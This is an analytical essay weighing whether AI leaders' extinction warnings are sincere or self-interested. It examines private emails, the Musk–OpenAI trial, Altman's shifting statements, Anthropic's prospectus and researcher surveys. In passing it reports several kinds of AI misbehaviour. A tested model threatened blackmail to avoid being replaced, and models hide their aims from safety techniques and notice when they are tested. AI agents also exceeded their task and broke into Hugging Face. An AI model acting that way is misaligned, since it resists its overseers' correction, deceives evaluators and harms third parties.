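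It fits Anthropic less well, because Amodei kept asking for binding federal legislation after signing the accord. His November plan would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's release. As with licences, the largest companies could most easily afford the tests and would be the obvious choice to advise on them. The R Street Institute would rather leave the rules to competing private bodies, such as insurers and industry associations, so that the industry could not gain control by capturing a single regulator. But Birhane and colleagues count standards written by groups of companies as a method of capture itself. Altman's plan carries that risk, since the biggest developers would agree on limits that later competitors would be expected to accept.

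## What they said earlier, in private and under oath

Old records can test the claim that the leaders invented the danger for gain. A leader who invented it would have had no reason to talk about it before he could benefit, or in emails and diaries he didn't expect outsiders to read. The records are much less useful for testing whether he later talked about a real fear more often because doing so benefited him.

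Suppose, using made-up figures, that 60% of leaders who really feared AI in 2015 left some record of it at the time, but only 5% of those who made the fear up later did. Finding such a record would then multiply the odds that the fear was real by twelve. But it wouldn't show whether a leader had talked about that fear steadily since 2015 or had become much louder before a share sale. Telling these apart requires comparing what each leader said at different times and to different audiences.

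### Amodei as a biologist and an employee

Of these leaders, Amodei was on record the longest before his company existed. On 27 October 2013, he met Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and two others to discuss the strategy of Yudkowsky's institute. He was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, with no job in technology and nothing to sell. Astral Codex Ten points to the 62-page transcript. The institute published an edited version a few months later, so the conversation wasn't secret, but few people would have read it.

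By July 2017 he was working on safety at OpenAI, and he described the job on the podcast *80,000 Hours*. The safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. They mostly did technical research, but also worked on how to get AI organisations to cooperate with each other and with policymakers. The interview was public, and he had an obvious interest in attracting recruits to such a small team. But OpenAI was a non-profit without a product, and promoting cooperation between rivals would be an odd way to seek commercial gain.

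The same year, Page Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to OpenAI's executives. His proposal is stronger evidence because it was internal and would have limited the company's own freedom. If talk of an arms race had been a company sales pitch, Brockman probably wouldn't have asked how the idea would help OpenAI win. However, the story relies on what Hedley told *The New Yorker* years later about an argument his side had lost.

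Amodei's private communications since founding Anthropic also include a lot about winning and money. In April 2023, a month before he signed the statement on extinction, TechCrunch obtained a fundraising document in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In July 2025 *Wired* published a message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf states, though this would probably enrich dictators. He wrote that he wasn't thrilled about it, but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

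In the fundraising document, he offers investors a decisive lead, the kind he had feared in 2017 that companies would race for. Neither document shows that he had stopped believing in the danger. He would defend the offer with the argument from competition, which here supports doing exactly what an ordinary ambitious founder would want to do.

### The emails behind OpenAI

The best private record of what Altman, Musk, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever said comes from OpenAI's first three years, because Musk and OpenAI have both published old emails to support their sides of a lawsuit.

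On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through some kind of non-profit, but the staff would earn what they might at a successful start-up. He said they would of course support all regulation. In June he wrote that the aim was to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which seemed to him the safest kind of future. He also wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement", and Musk agreed to everything.

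So Altman used the argument from competition in private before OpenAI existed, and he used it to justify starting another competitor. But the emails are weaker evidence of fear than they look. Altman wanted Musk's money, and Musk had spent the previous year publicly calling AI an existential threat, so anyone pitching an AI project to him would have mentioned safety. In his federal complaint, Musk accused Altman of preying on his fear of AI to win his support. Altman's blog posts of February 2015 came three months before the first of these emails, so he didn't invent the fear for this pitch. But he was already spending time with people who welcomed such fears.

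Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, wrote a more revealing email on 2 January 2016, after Musk shared an article in which Scott Alexander asked whether it was wise to publish powerful AI for everyone. Sutskever wrote that the danger was a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing all of OpenAI's research could help someone unscrupulous with a lot of computers reach superintelligence first. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment, and Musk answered the email with "Yup."

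Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly announced itself as a laboratory that would share its work. In the email, its research director, Sutskever, was more worried than the company sounded in public, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the fear were for show. OpenAI published the email in 2024 to prove that Musk had accepted less openness, not to prove that Sutskever was afraid. The email also shows that in this small group, a public principle could also serve as a recruiting tool.

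Musk's emails express both fear of AI and fear of losing to a rival. In February 2016 he urged his colleagues to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, and wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought the result would be very bad if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark described hearing Musk argue about AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, at a party. Tegmark wrote that Page accused Musk of being "speciesist" for favouring humans over digital minds. Tegmark is a friendly witness, since his institute had taken $10 million from Musk, but he published the account years before the lawsuit gave anyone a reason to embellish it.

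In 2017 the founders realised they would need far more money than a non-profit could easily raise, and discussed setting up a company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest thoughts". They reminded Musk that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and wrote that the proposed structure would let Musk become the dictator. They also told Altman that his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" Musk replied the same day that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to the non-profit.

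The email makes it likely that the fear of concentrated power, which Altman put on his short list of dangers in September 2026, goes back at least nine years inside OpenAI. People who only pretended to have this fear would have had no need to raise it in a private quarrel about shares, though it was also a convenient argument for two men who didn't want Musk as their boss.

By early 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was certain to fail against Google and proposed attaching it to Tesla, his car company. OpenAI's other leaders refused, and he left the board. That December he wrote that without a dramatic change OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. He may have despaired because he believed the wrong people would build superintelligence. As Tesla's largest shareholder, he would also have benefited if the company had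 gained a leading AI laboratory.

Brockman's diary is the most private of these records, since he presumably wrote it only for himself. In entries from 2017 that became public in January 2026, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit from Musk and convert it without him. OpenAI objected that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary out of context. Even in context, the first entry is hard to read as anything but a wish to be very rich. Brockman could still have believed in the danger, because a person can want a billion dollars and also worry about extinction. But the diary is a reason to put less trust in his later claims to be acting for humanity.

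Hassabis was not a party to the lawsuit, so the emails mostly show what his competitors feared he would do. We know little about his own views in those years. When the founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted on an ethics board for AI. That fits with an early concern about misuse, but the board's membership and work stayed secret.

### What the trial settled

Musk's case against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The trial lasted three weeks and included hundreds of pieces of evidence. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). On the verdict form, they answered only the questions about the deadline and did not rule on his allegations (The Decoder, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and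 said substantial evidence supported it.

Musk, who had asked for up to $134 billion, called the result a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Bloomberg Law reported that the case was going to appeal with its core claims untested. No court has therefore decided whether Altman and Brockman deceived Musk about the non-profit, let alone whether any of the three was sincere about AI risk. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk's donations came with no conditions and that the company had to restructure to keep up with Google DeepMind.

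The testimony hurt Altman's credibility. Several witnesses described him as untruthful, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*. Sutskever had already confirmed under oath, in an October 2025 deposition, that he wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors in 2023. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever also admitted that much of the material came from one colleague, Mira Murati, and that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within five days.

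If Altman often told people what they wanted to hear, his assurances about his own motives are weak evidence. A man who adapts to his audience will exaggerate the danger to some people and play it down to others, so the habit doesn't show which he is doing in any given warning. Looking at how his warnings changed with his circumstances is a better way to judge them.

### Altman from 2015 to 2026

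The table sets out what Altman said about the danger and what he wanted governments to do, next to OpenAI's situation at the time.

| Date | The danger | What governments should do | OpenAI's situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | "Probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Regulate superhuman AI | Not yet founded |
| January to May 2023 | At worst "lights out for all of us"; the industry could do "significant harm to the world" | License the most capable models | New investment from Microsoft, well ahead of competitors |
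| May and June 2025 | "The takeoff has started", but so far life feels less strange than one might expect | Avoid requiring approval before release | Raising up to $40 billion |
| June 2026 | A few companies or governments controlling AI | Share access widely | Draft prospectus submitted |
| July 2026 | Chance of AI wiping out humanity very low | Nothing specific | Its agents break into Hugging Face |
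| September 2026 | AI could go very badly through loss of control or concentrated power | Set mandatory national rules | No listing in 2026 |

The Senate hearing of May 2023 is the best test, because Altman spoke under oath to people who could have given him the licensing system he was asking for. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity, suggested that Altman might have meant jobs, and asked about his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and said he expected better ones to appear. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was testifying beside him, told the senators that he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear and that they ought to find out what was. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world, but he still didn't mention extinction.

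He passed up the chance to mention extinction to the senators, but two weeks later he signed the statement that did. He may have thought the senators would find the idea ridiculous, or his lawyers may have advised against it. Whatever the reason, he softened the warning when it would have been most useful for getting favourable regulation. That counts against the crudest version of the theory that AI leaders talk about extinction to frighten senators into passing a licensing law.

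By May 2025, Altman's remedy had changed almost completely. At another Senate hearing that month, Senator Ted Cruz asked him how a European-style system of prior approval would affect America's position in AI, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". In 2023 he had asked for licences, which are a form of prior approval. He could point out that he had wanted them only for models above a high threshold, or that Chinese competition had become stronger. But the new answer also suited the Trump administration and his company, which was about to release a series of more powerful models.

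Altman's tone doesn't follow OpenAI's need for investment the way Andrew Ng's theory predicts. He sounded most relaxed in 2025, when OpenAI was raising more money than ever, and became more alarmed in the month he ruled out a share sale for 2026. His tone fits the political climate better. He asked for licences when Democrats controlled the Senate and ministers were worried about ChatGPT, and turned against prior approval after the White House changed hands. The exception is September 2026, when he contradicted an administration that didn't want to hear about the danger. By then OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, which gave him a new reason to be afraid and an urgent reason to look responsible.

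Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Altman argued for distributing AI broadly instead of leaving it to a handful of companies or governments. He has been fairly steady on this point, which is close to the "individual empowerment" in his June 2015 email to Musk. That long history shows that he didn't make up the belief for the share listing. But the belief also suits someone whose company sells AI to hundreds of millions of people, and its history doesn't show that he ever gave up anything for it.

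### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue if that document misstated or omitted something important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. The directors, the officers who signed and the banks that sold the shares are liable too unless they can show they took reasonable care. Lying in the document is a crime. An essay or a podcast interview by the head of an unlisted company carries far less legal risk.

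Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement to the regulator in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to list. Companies may keep such drafts confidential until shortly before they start selling shares, and OpenAI has not published its draft. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is public, so it can be compared with what Amodei has said.

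People had wondered for weeks how Anthropic's lawyers would handle the subject. In September, after the warnings by Coxon and Hubinger, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried drafting one. The State of AI noted that Anthropic had faced unusually few consequences for discussing existential risk, and that the company would now have to state its beliefs in a document that its officers and directors signed.

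Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misused it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. It said people "both within our organization" and outside it had raised this concern, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Anthropic devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks. Musk's company SpaceX devoted 38 pages to them in a prospectus that KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) put at more than 250 pages. SpaceX is also a rocket and satellite business, so the comparison is weak evidence of how Musk and Amodei differ over AI.

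Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlighted Anthropic's admission that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or put flaws into its successors. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques by hiding their aims. Anthropic warned that a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, to cover. In the draft Reuters saw in September, the company conceded that models may notice when someone is testing them, which it called "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* added that the draft gave no figure for Anthropic's safety spending.

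All this matches the substance of Amodei's speeches and essays, including his September warning about misaligned agents. If the company had left that danger out, anyone could have accused him of telling the public one thing and his shareholders another.

However, shareholders sue over dangers that a company left out and hardly ever over dangers that it exaggerated, so lawyers list nearly everything. Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, said in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic had even less choice than most, because after Hubinger's public estimate, leaving the danger of extinction out of its prospectus would have exposed it to lawsuits. The risk section is good evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought the danger too important to omit, but we can't infer from it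 how likely the executives think extinction is.

The prospectus is more informative where it is milder than the speeches. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. If executives used talk of extinction to impress investors, the prospectus would be an obvious place to emphasize it, but Anthropic seems to have done the opposite. Some of this may just be how securities lawyers write, but they write that way because they don't expect alarm to sell shares.

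The conditional wording can also make a danger sound more remote than the company's own research does. Anthropic told investors that future models "could" try to avoid being shut down, including by "behaviour resembling blackmail". In May 2025 it had published a test in which Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at an invented company, often threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to stop him from replacing it. American courts have sometimes found it misleading to describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. Anthropic's wording is easier to defend because the model threatened only a fictional engineer. Still, someone who read only the prospectus might think nobody had seen such behaviour yet.

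The sharpest difference concerns recursive self-improvement, whose early stages Amodei gave in September as one of his two reasons for slowing down. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors that using AI to build better AI was the core of its business plan, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. It also told them that, apart from the embedded evaluators, Amodei's pacing plan had to apply to the whole industry. This doesn't strictly contradict his essay, which had asked for a coordinated slowdown, but the public heard mainly about the danger of recursive self-improvement, while investors learned that Anthropic would keep pursuing it for as long as everyone else did.

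The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of advanced AI for humanity's benefit. It also quoted Anthropic's warning that the company "cannot assure" investors it will achieve that purpose, a caveat any careful lawyer would insist on.

Amodei spoke much more firmly when the shares began trading on 19 November. In a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and this time he made no exception for what competitors might do. Anthropic had set the price of its shares the day before, so he wasn't trying to raise the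 price of the offering. The promise also carries legal risk, because investors in a listed company can sue an executive who deliberately misleads them. But shareholders will find it hard to hold him to it by voting because, by thezvi's account, the founders collectively control a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

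## Who else warns, and which AI leaders do not

Comparing people whose interests differ is another way to test the explanations. If money or influence drives the warnings, people who gain nothing from them should mostly keep quiet, and company heads who could gain should mostly warn too. If the leaders warn because they are afraid, outsiders who know as much about AI should often be afraid too.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

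Katja Grace leads the best-known survey of AI researchers, which began in 2016, and explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her latest round went out in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered this question, and their estimates had a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. More than half of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

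The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. The median doubled to 10%, but opinion probably moved less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half say 10% or higher. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already said 10% or higher, depending on how Grace's team worded the question.

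The results also depend on who replied. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone it could reach who had published in six leading conferences and journals, about 20,000 people. Of these, 15% took part. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and the team paid people to answer. In 2024 about a tenth replied. If everyone who did not reply thought the danger was zero, about 5% of the researchers contacted would put it at 10% or more.

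The others were very unlikely to be so united. In 2023, people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. They are unlikely to have filled in a long survey because they feared extinction. Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions annoyed them. Women replied less often and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often, but those who replied were more worried, so the known gaps in response don't all exaggerate the fear.

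Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the framing of the 2023 questions. Someone who has never considered extinction may give it a few per cent just because a researcher asked about it. AI Impacts replies that half the respondents had first answered a question about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality. It also randomly assigned people different versions of the extinction question. The median was 10% among people asked about humans dying out or losing power because they could not control AI, and 5% among those asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because the broader event includes the narrower one and must be at least as likely.

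The survey therefore can't distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk, and some people who say 5% may just mean "very unlikely". Grace calls the answers rough estimates, but they are good enough to test whether only people with a commercial interest in AI are worried. In 2023, academics and people in industry both gave medians of at least 5%. If the companies' interests had produced the fear, academics should have been much less worried. Academics have a small interest of their own, since public alarm can bring research grants, and Grace acknowledges that her group has links to the AI safety community.

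*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Company researchers may know more about what unreleased models can do, or they may have joined those companies because they expected explosive growth. A sample of 25 is too small to show which. Krueger also runs Evitable, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, so he isn't neutral.

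Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a newer survey, also small, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system could be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% not at all plausible. Nearly four in ten wanted to slow down work on the most advanced systems. But 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect to be fairly or very good, and most thought the way people use AI was a bigger danger than loss of control.

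Self-selected groups can give far higher estimates. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk gave a median of about 50% before the event began, ten times the median of the 2023 survey. The two groups answered slightly different questions more than two years apart, but much of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. People who resign in protest are also self-selected, so their views call for the same caution.

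### What the people who left gave up

Answering a survey requires no sacrifice, while resigning can mean giving up a lot of money. People who defend the leaders' sincerity often point to Hinton, Bengio, Kokotajlo and Coxon, but the four gave up very different things.

Hinton gave up a senior post at Google in 2023, but not a career, and he had already made his fortune by selling his start-up to the company for $44 million. Losing the post probably mattered less to him than the blow to his pride, because the work he now fears won him a Turing Award and, in 2024, a share of the Nobel Prize in physics. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026), he told the BBC in September that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knew how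 to estimate it. Hubinger had published much the same figure that week, so Hinton's remark is evidence that he agreed with it, but not that he had worked out the number independently.

Bengio had no job at a leading AI company to give up. He is a professor in Montreal, and a software company bought Element AI, which he co-founded, in 2020. He has spent much of his time since 2023 on the dangers of AI, and in March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon". In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to design safer AI. It depends on donors who take the danger seriously, so he now has a modest interest in the warnings, which he did not have when he began making them.

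Kokotajlo took the clearest financial risk. He refused to promise OpenAI that he would stay silent, and he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. In May 2024, after journalists reported OpenAI's threat to cancel such shares, the company dropped the threat and he kept his. That doesn't make his refusal less sincere, because he expected to lose the shares when he refused.

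Coxon's financial sacrifice is harder to estimate, because no outsider has established how much more equity he would have received by staying. He resigned on 8 September 2026, at 27, ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. He had worked on making models more capable, not on a safety team. According to IBTimes Australia, he said many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He said Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

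Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) describes how his posts prompted other researchers to speak up. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* quotes Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, as saying many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jonathan Richard Schwarz had left DeepMind after seven years and turned down offers from other AI companies. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Christiano had belonged to the founders' circle for years, so his agreement with them is less surprising than Hinton's or Bengio's.

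Some of those who warn still work for AI companies. Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon, filmed interviews with 22 current and former employees and has released 12. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss. He also thinks the companies exaggerate their coordination problem, since any of them could stop on its own. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) adds that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave a figure of 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

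These people show that someone can still fear AI after losing a salary or shares, but they can't show how common that fear is. A frightened employee who quits may write a post that millions read, while one who leaves for a better job writes nothing. Smartmania notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented among them.

Former insiders also disagree with one another. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that nobody can test predictions of extinction, which makes them resemble religious arguments. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, told the same outlet that designing a deadly virus on a computer is a long way from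 making one. The order of the steps, the temperature and the environment all have to be right, and most attempts would probably fail. His argument makes one route to extinction look less likely, at least while AI lacks its own laboratories, but it doesn't cover a gradual loss of control without a virus.

### The leaders who reject the warnings

Some of the industry's most powerful people don't believe AI is likely to end in catastrophe, and they have reasons of their own.

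Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2017 that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being negative and in some ways irresponsible. In a July 2024 essay he argued that publishing models makes them safer. He wrote that most catastrophic stories about AI involve unintended harm, and that outsiders are more likely to find the faults that could cause it if they can inspect the system. He also argued that governments and large companies would have more computing power than criminals and could use the same models to stop deliberate misuse. He considered it more dangerous for a few companies to keep the best AI to themselves than to publish it.

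The argument is strongest for attacks that a defender can block, such as ordinary hacking, and weaker for an engineered virus, because one successful attacker may do immense harm before anyone has a vaccine. Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, when he wrote in a letter on "personal superintelligence" that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it published.

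Huang mainly criticizes the people who give the warnings. In June 2025 he told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He said Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Anthropic replied that Amodei had never claimed this. Huang also argued that people who want safe AI should develop it in the open, as medical researchers do. In January 2026 he added that predictions of doom frighten people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. AI companies do fix many faults through more engineering, but the same investment also makes models more capable, and Huang doesn't explain why safety should improve faster than capability.

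LeCun has the most developed scientific case against the warnings. He led AI research at Meta for a decade and left in late 2025 to found a company, Advanced Machine Intelligence. He thinks language models are a dead end because they learn from text and don't understand the physical world or plan well, so he believes people are worrying about a machine that nobody yet knows how to build.

He also denies that a more intelligent machine would want to take over. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people seek power because they evolved as social animals that compete for status. They said machines have no such history and would dominate people only if somebody built that desire into them. Bostrom argues that almost any aim could lead a machine to seek power, even without a built-in desire to dominate. LeCun replies that engineers would write limits into the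 machine's aims and test each version, much as they gradually made jet engines reliable.

The disagreement is thus about whether engineers will get enough chances to correct their mistakes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are evidence against complacency, since they went beyond their task at a company with plenty of safety staff. But Hugging Face contained them with an open-weight AI tool, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*, so engineers at least had a chance to learn from this failure, as in LeCun's jet engine example. The agents were also built on language models, which LeCun has long said are hard to control.

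### How well each explanation fits the leaders

The table compares what seven leaders say with what three explanations predict. If warnings mainly bring publicity and investment, anyone who sells or builds advanced AI should warn. If leaders warn to get favourable rules, the sellers of leading closed models should warn, while challengers and sellers of chips or open-weight models should stay calm. If leaders say what they believe, their current views should match those they expressed years ago. The table has no column for competition because it explains how frightened leaders act but doesn't predict which leaders will be frightened.

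| Leader | What the company sells | Publicity predicts | Favourable rules predict | Earlier views predict | What the leader says |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Access to closed models | Warning | Warning | Warning (2013) | Warns |
| Altman | Access to mostly closed models | Warning | Warning | Warning (2015) | Warns, but his tone varies |
| Hassabis | Google's closed and open models | Warning | Warning | Warning (2015) | Warns |
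| Musk | Access to Grok, a late challenger | Warning | Calm | Warning (2014) | Warns |
| Zuckerberg | Mostly advertising, but Meta also publishes open-weight models | Warning | Calm | Calm (2017) | Mostly calm |
| Huang | Chips for training and running AI | Warning | Calm | No clear prediction | Dismisses the warnings |
| LeCun | A different kind of AI, still at the research stage | Warning | Calm | Calm (2019) | Dismisses the warnings |

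The publicity explanation fits worst because it fails for Zuckerberg, Huang and LeCun. All three want investors or customers to believe AI is powerful, but none of them promotes it by talking about extinction. The explanation that leaders want favourable rules fits everyone except Musk. Leaders' earlier views match what they say now in every case where those views allow a prediction, but this is weak evidence because most people keep expressing the same opinions. A leader could also have formed his opinion in 2017 because of his business and still hold it in 2026.

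Huang's calm fits his financial interest at least as well as Amodei's alarm fits his. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if governments limited training, and export controls have already cost it sales in China. A law that held developers liable for misuse after release would affect Meta's open-weight models most, because Meta can't recall them. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings because he profits from them should also discount Huang's and Zuckerberg's reassurances for the same reason. Amodei would lose money from strict limits too, unless they hurt his rivals more.

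LeCun has kept the same opinion of AI risk even though his commercial interest has changed. At Meta he defended open-weight models. His new company needs investors to believe that language models are reaching their limits, a belief that also makes warnings about those models look exaggerated. Of the three men who shared the Turing Award, LeCun is the only one who runs an AI company and the only one who isn't worried. That is the opposite of what one would expect if owning an AI company made people talk about extinction, though three people are too few to prove much.

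Musk's warnings are the hardest to explain by self-interest alone. He was a small investor in AI when he first warned about it in 2014, then the co-chair of a non-profit laboratory, then a former donor with no stake in it, and since 2023 he has owned a competitor. He kept warning as his interests changed, which is good evidence that he believes the danger is real. His consistency doesn't explain why he chose to speak at particular moments, such as March 2023.

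People at the same company can also disagree. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI laboratory, signed the employees' letter of July 2026. Information Age quotes his warning that AI is advancing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for" and could bring unprecedented risks if nobody manages it. He and Zuckerberg both profit if Meta succeeds, so Meta's interests can't explain why Zhao sounds more alarmed. Their backgrounds may matter more, since Zhao helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI before joining Meta, while Zuckerberg built a social network.

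### What ordinary companies admit about AI

Most large companies say far less about the dangers of AI than any of the leaders who warn. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched annual reports and other public documents on AI from 200 companies for 24 kinds of AI risk. They chose the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 at random from the next 900. A language model marked passages that recognised a risk, and people checked the results. A company counted as recognising a risk even if it described no response to it.

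Among the 100 largest companies, 32% named no AI risk. For the 1,000 largest, the researchers estimate 62%, plus or minus about eight percentage points. The companies that did name risks most often cited discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and harm to human creativity.

Companies that develop general-purpose AI named the most risks. The 13 among the largest 100 companies named an average of 8.1 of the 24 risks, compared with 2.9 for all 100. Eleven of the 13 mentioned discrimination, but only two mentioned misalignment. None of the 100 recognised the danger of a race in which developers neglect safety, although Hassabis and many others in the industry often talk about it. Nor did any mention the concentration of power, which Altman put on his short list of dangers in September.

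The researchers compared these answers with the judgement of 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts put the race and the concentration of power among the five most severe risks. They thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no extra measures. A loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it.

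OpenAI and Anthropic were not in the sample because neither had listed its shares when the researchers chose the companies in December 2025. The study therefore describes ordinary corporate practice rather than that of the two companies whose leaders warn most. It also leaves out private work on safety, and the researchers collected nearly all the documents before the summer's hacking incidents. Only 16 of the 173 companies invited to correct the record replied.

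American companies have more reason to be candid in their annual reports (Form 10-K), which, like prospectuses, can lead to lawsuits. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports for words such as "machine learning". The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in the reports for 2020 to 43% in those for 2024. About 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not when describing their business, which suggests that many were worried about how others would use it.

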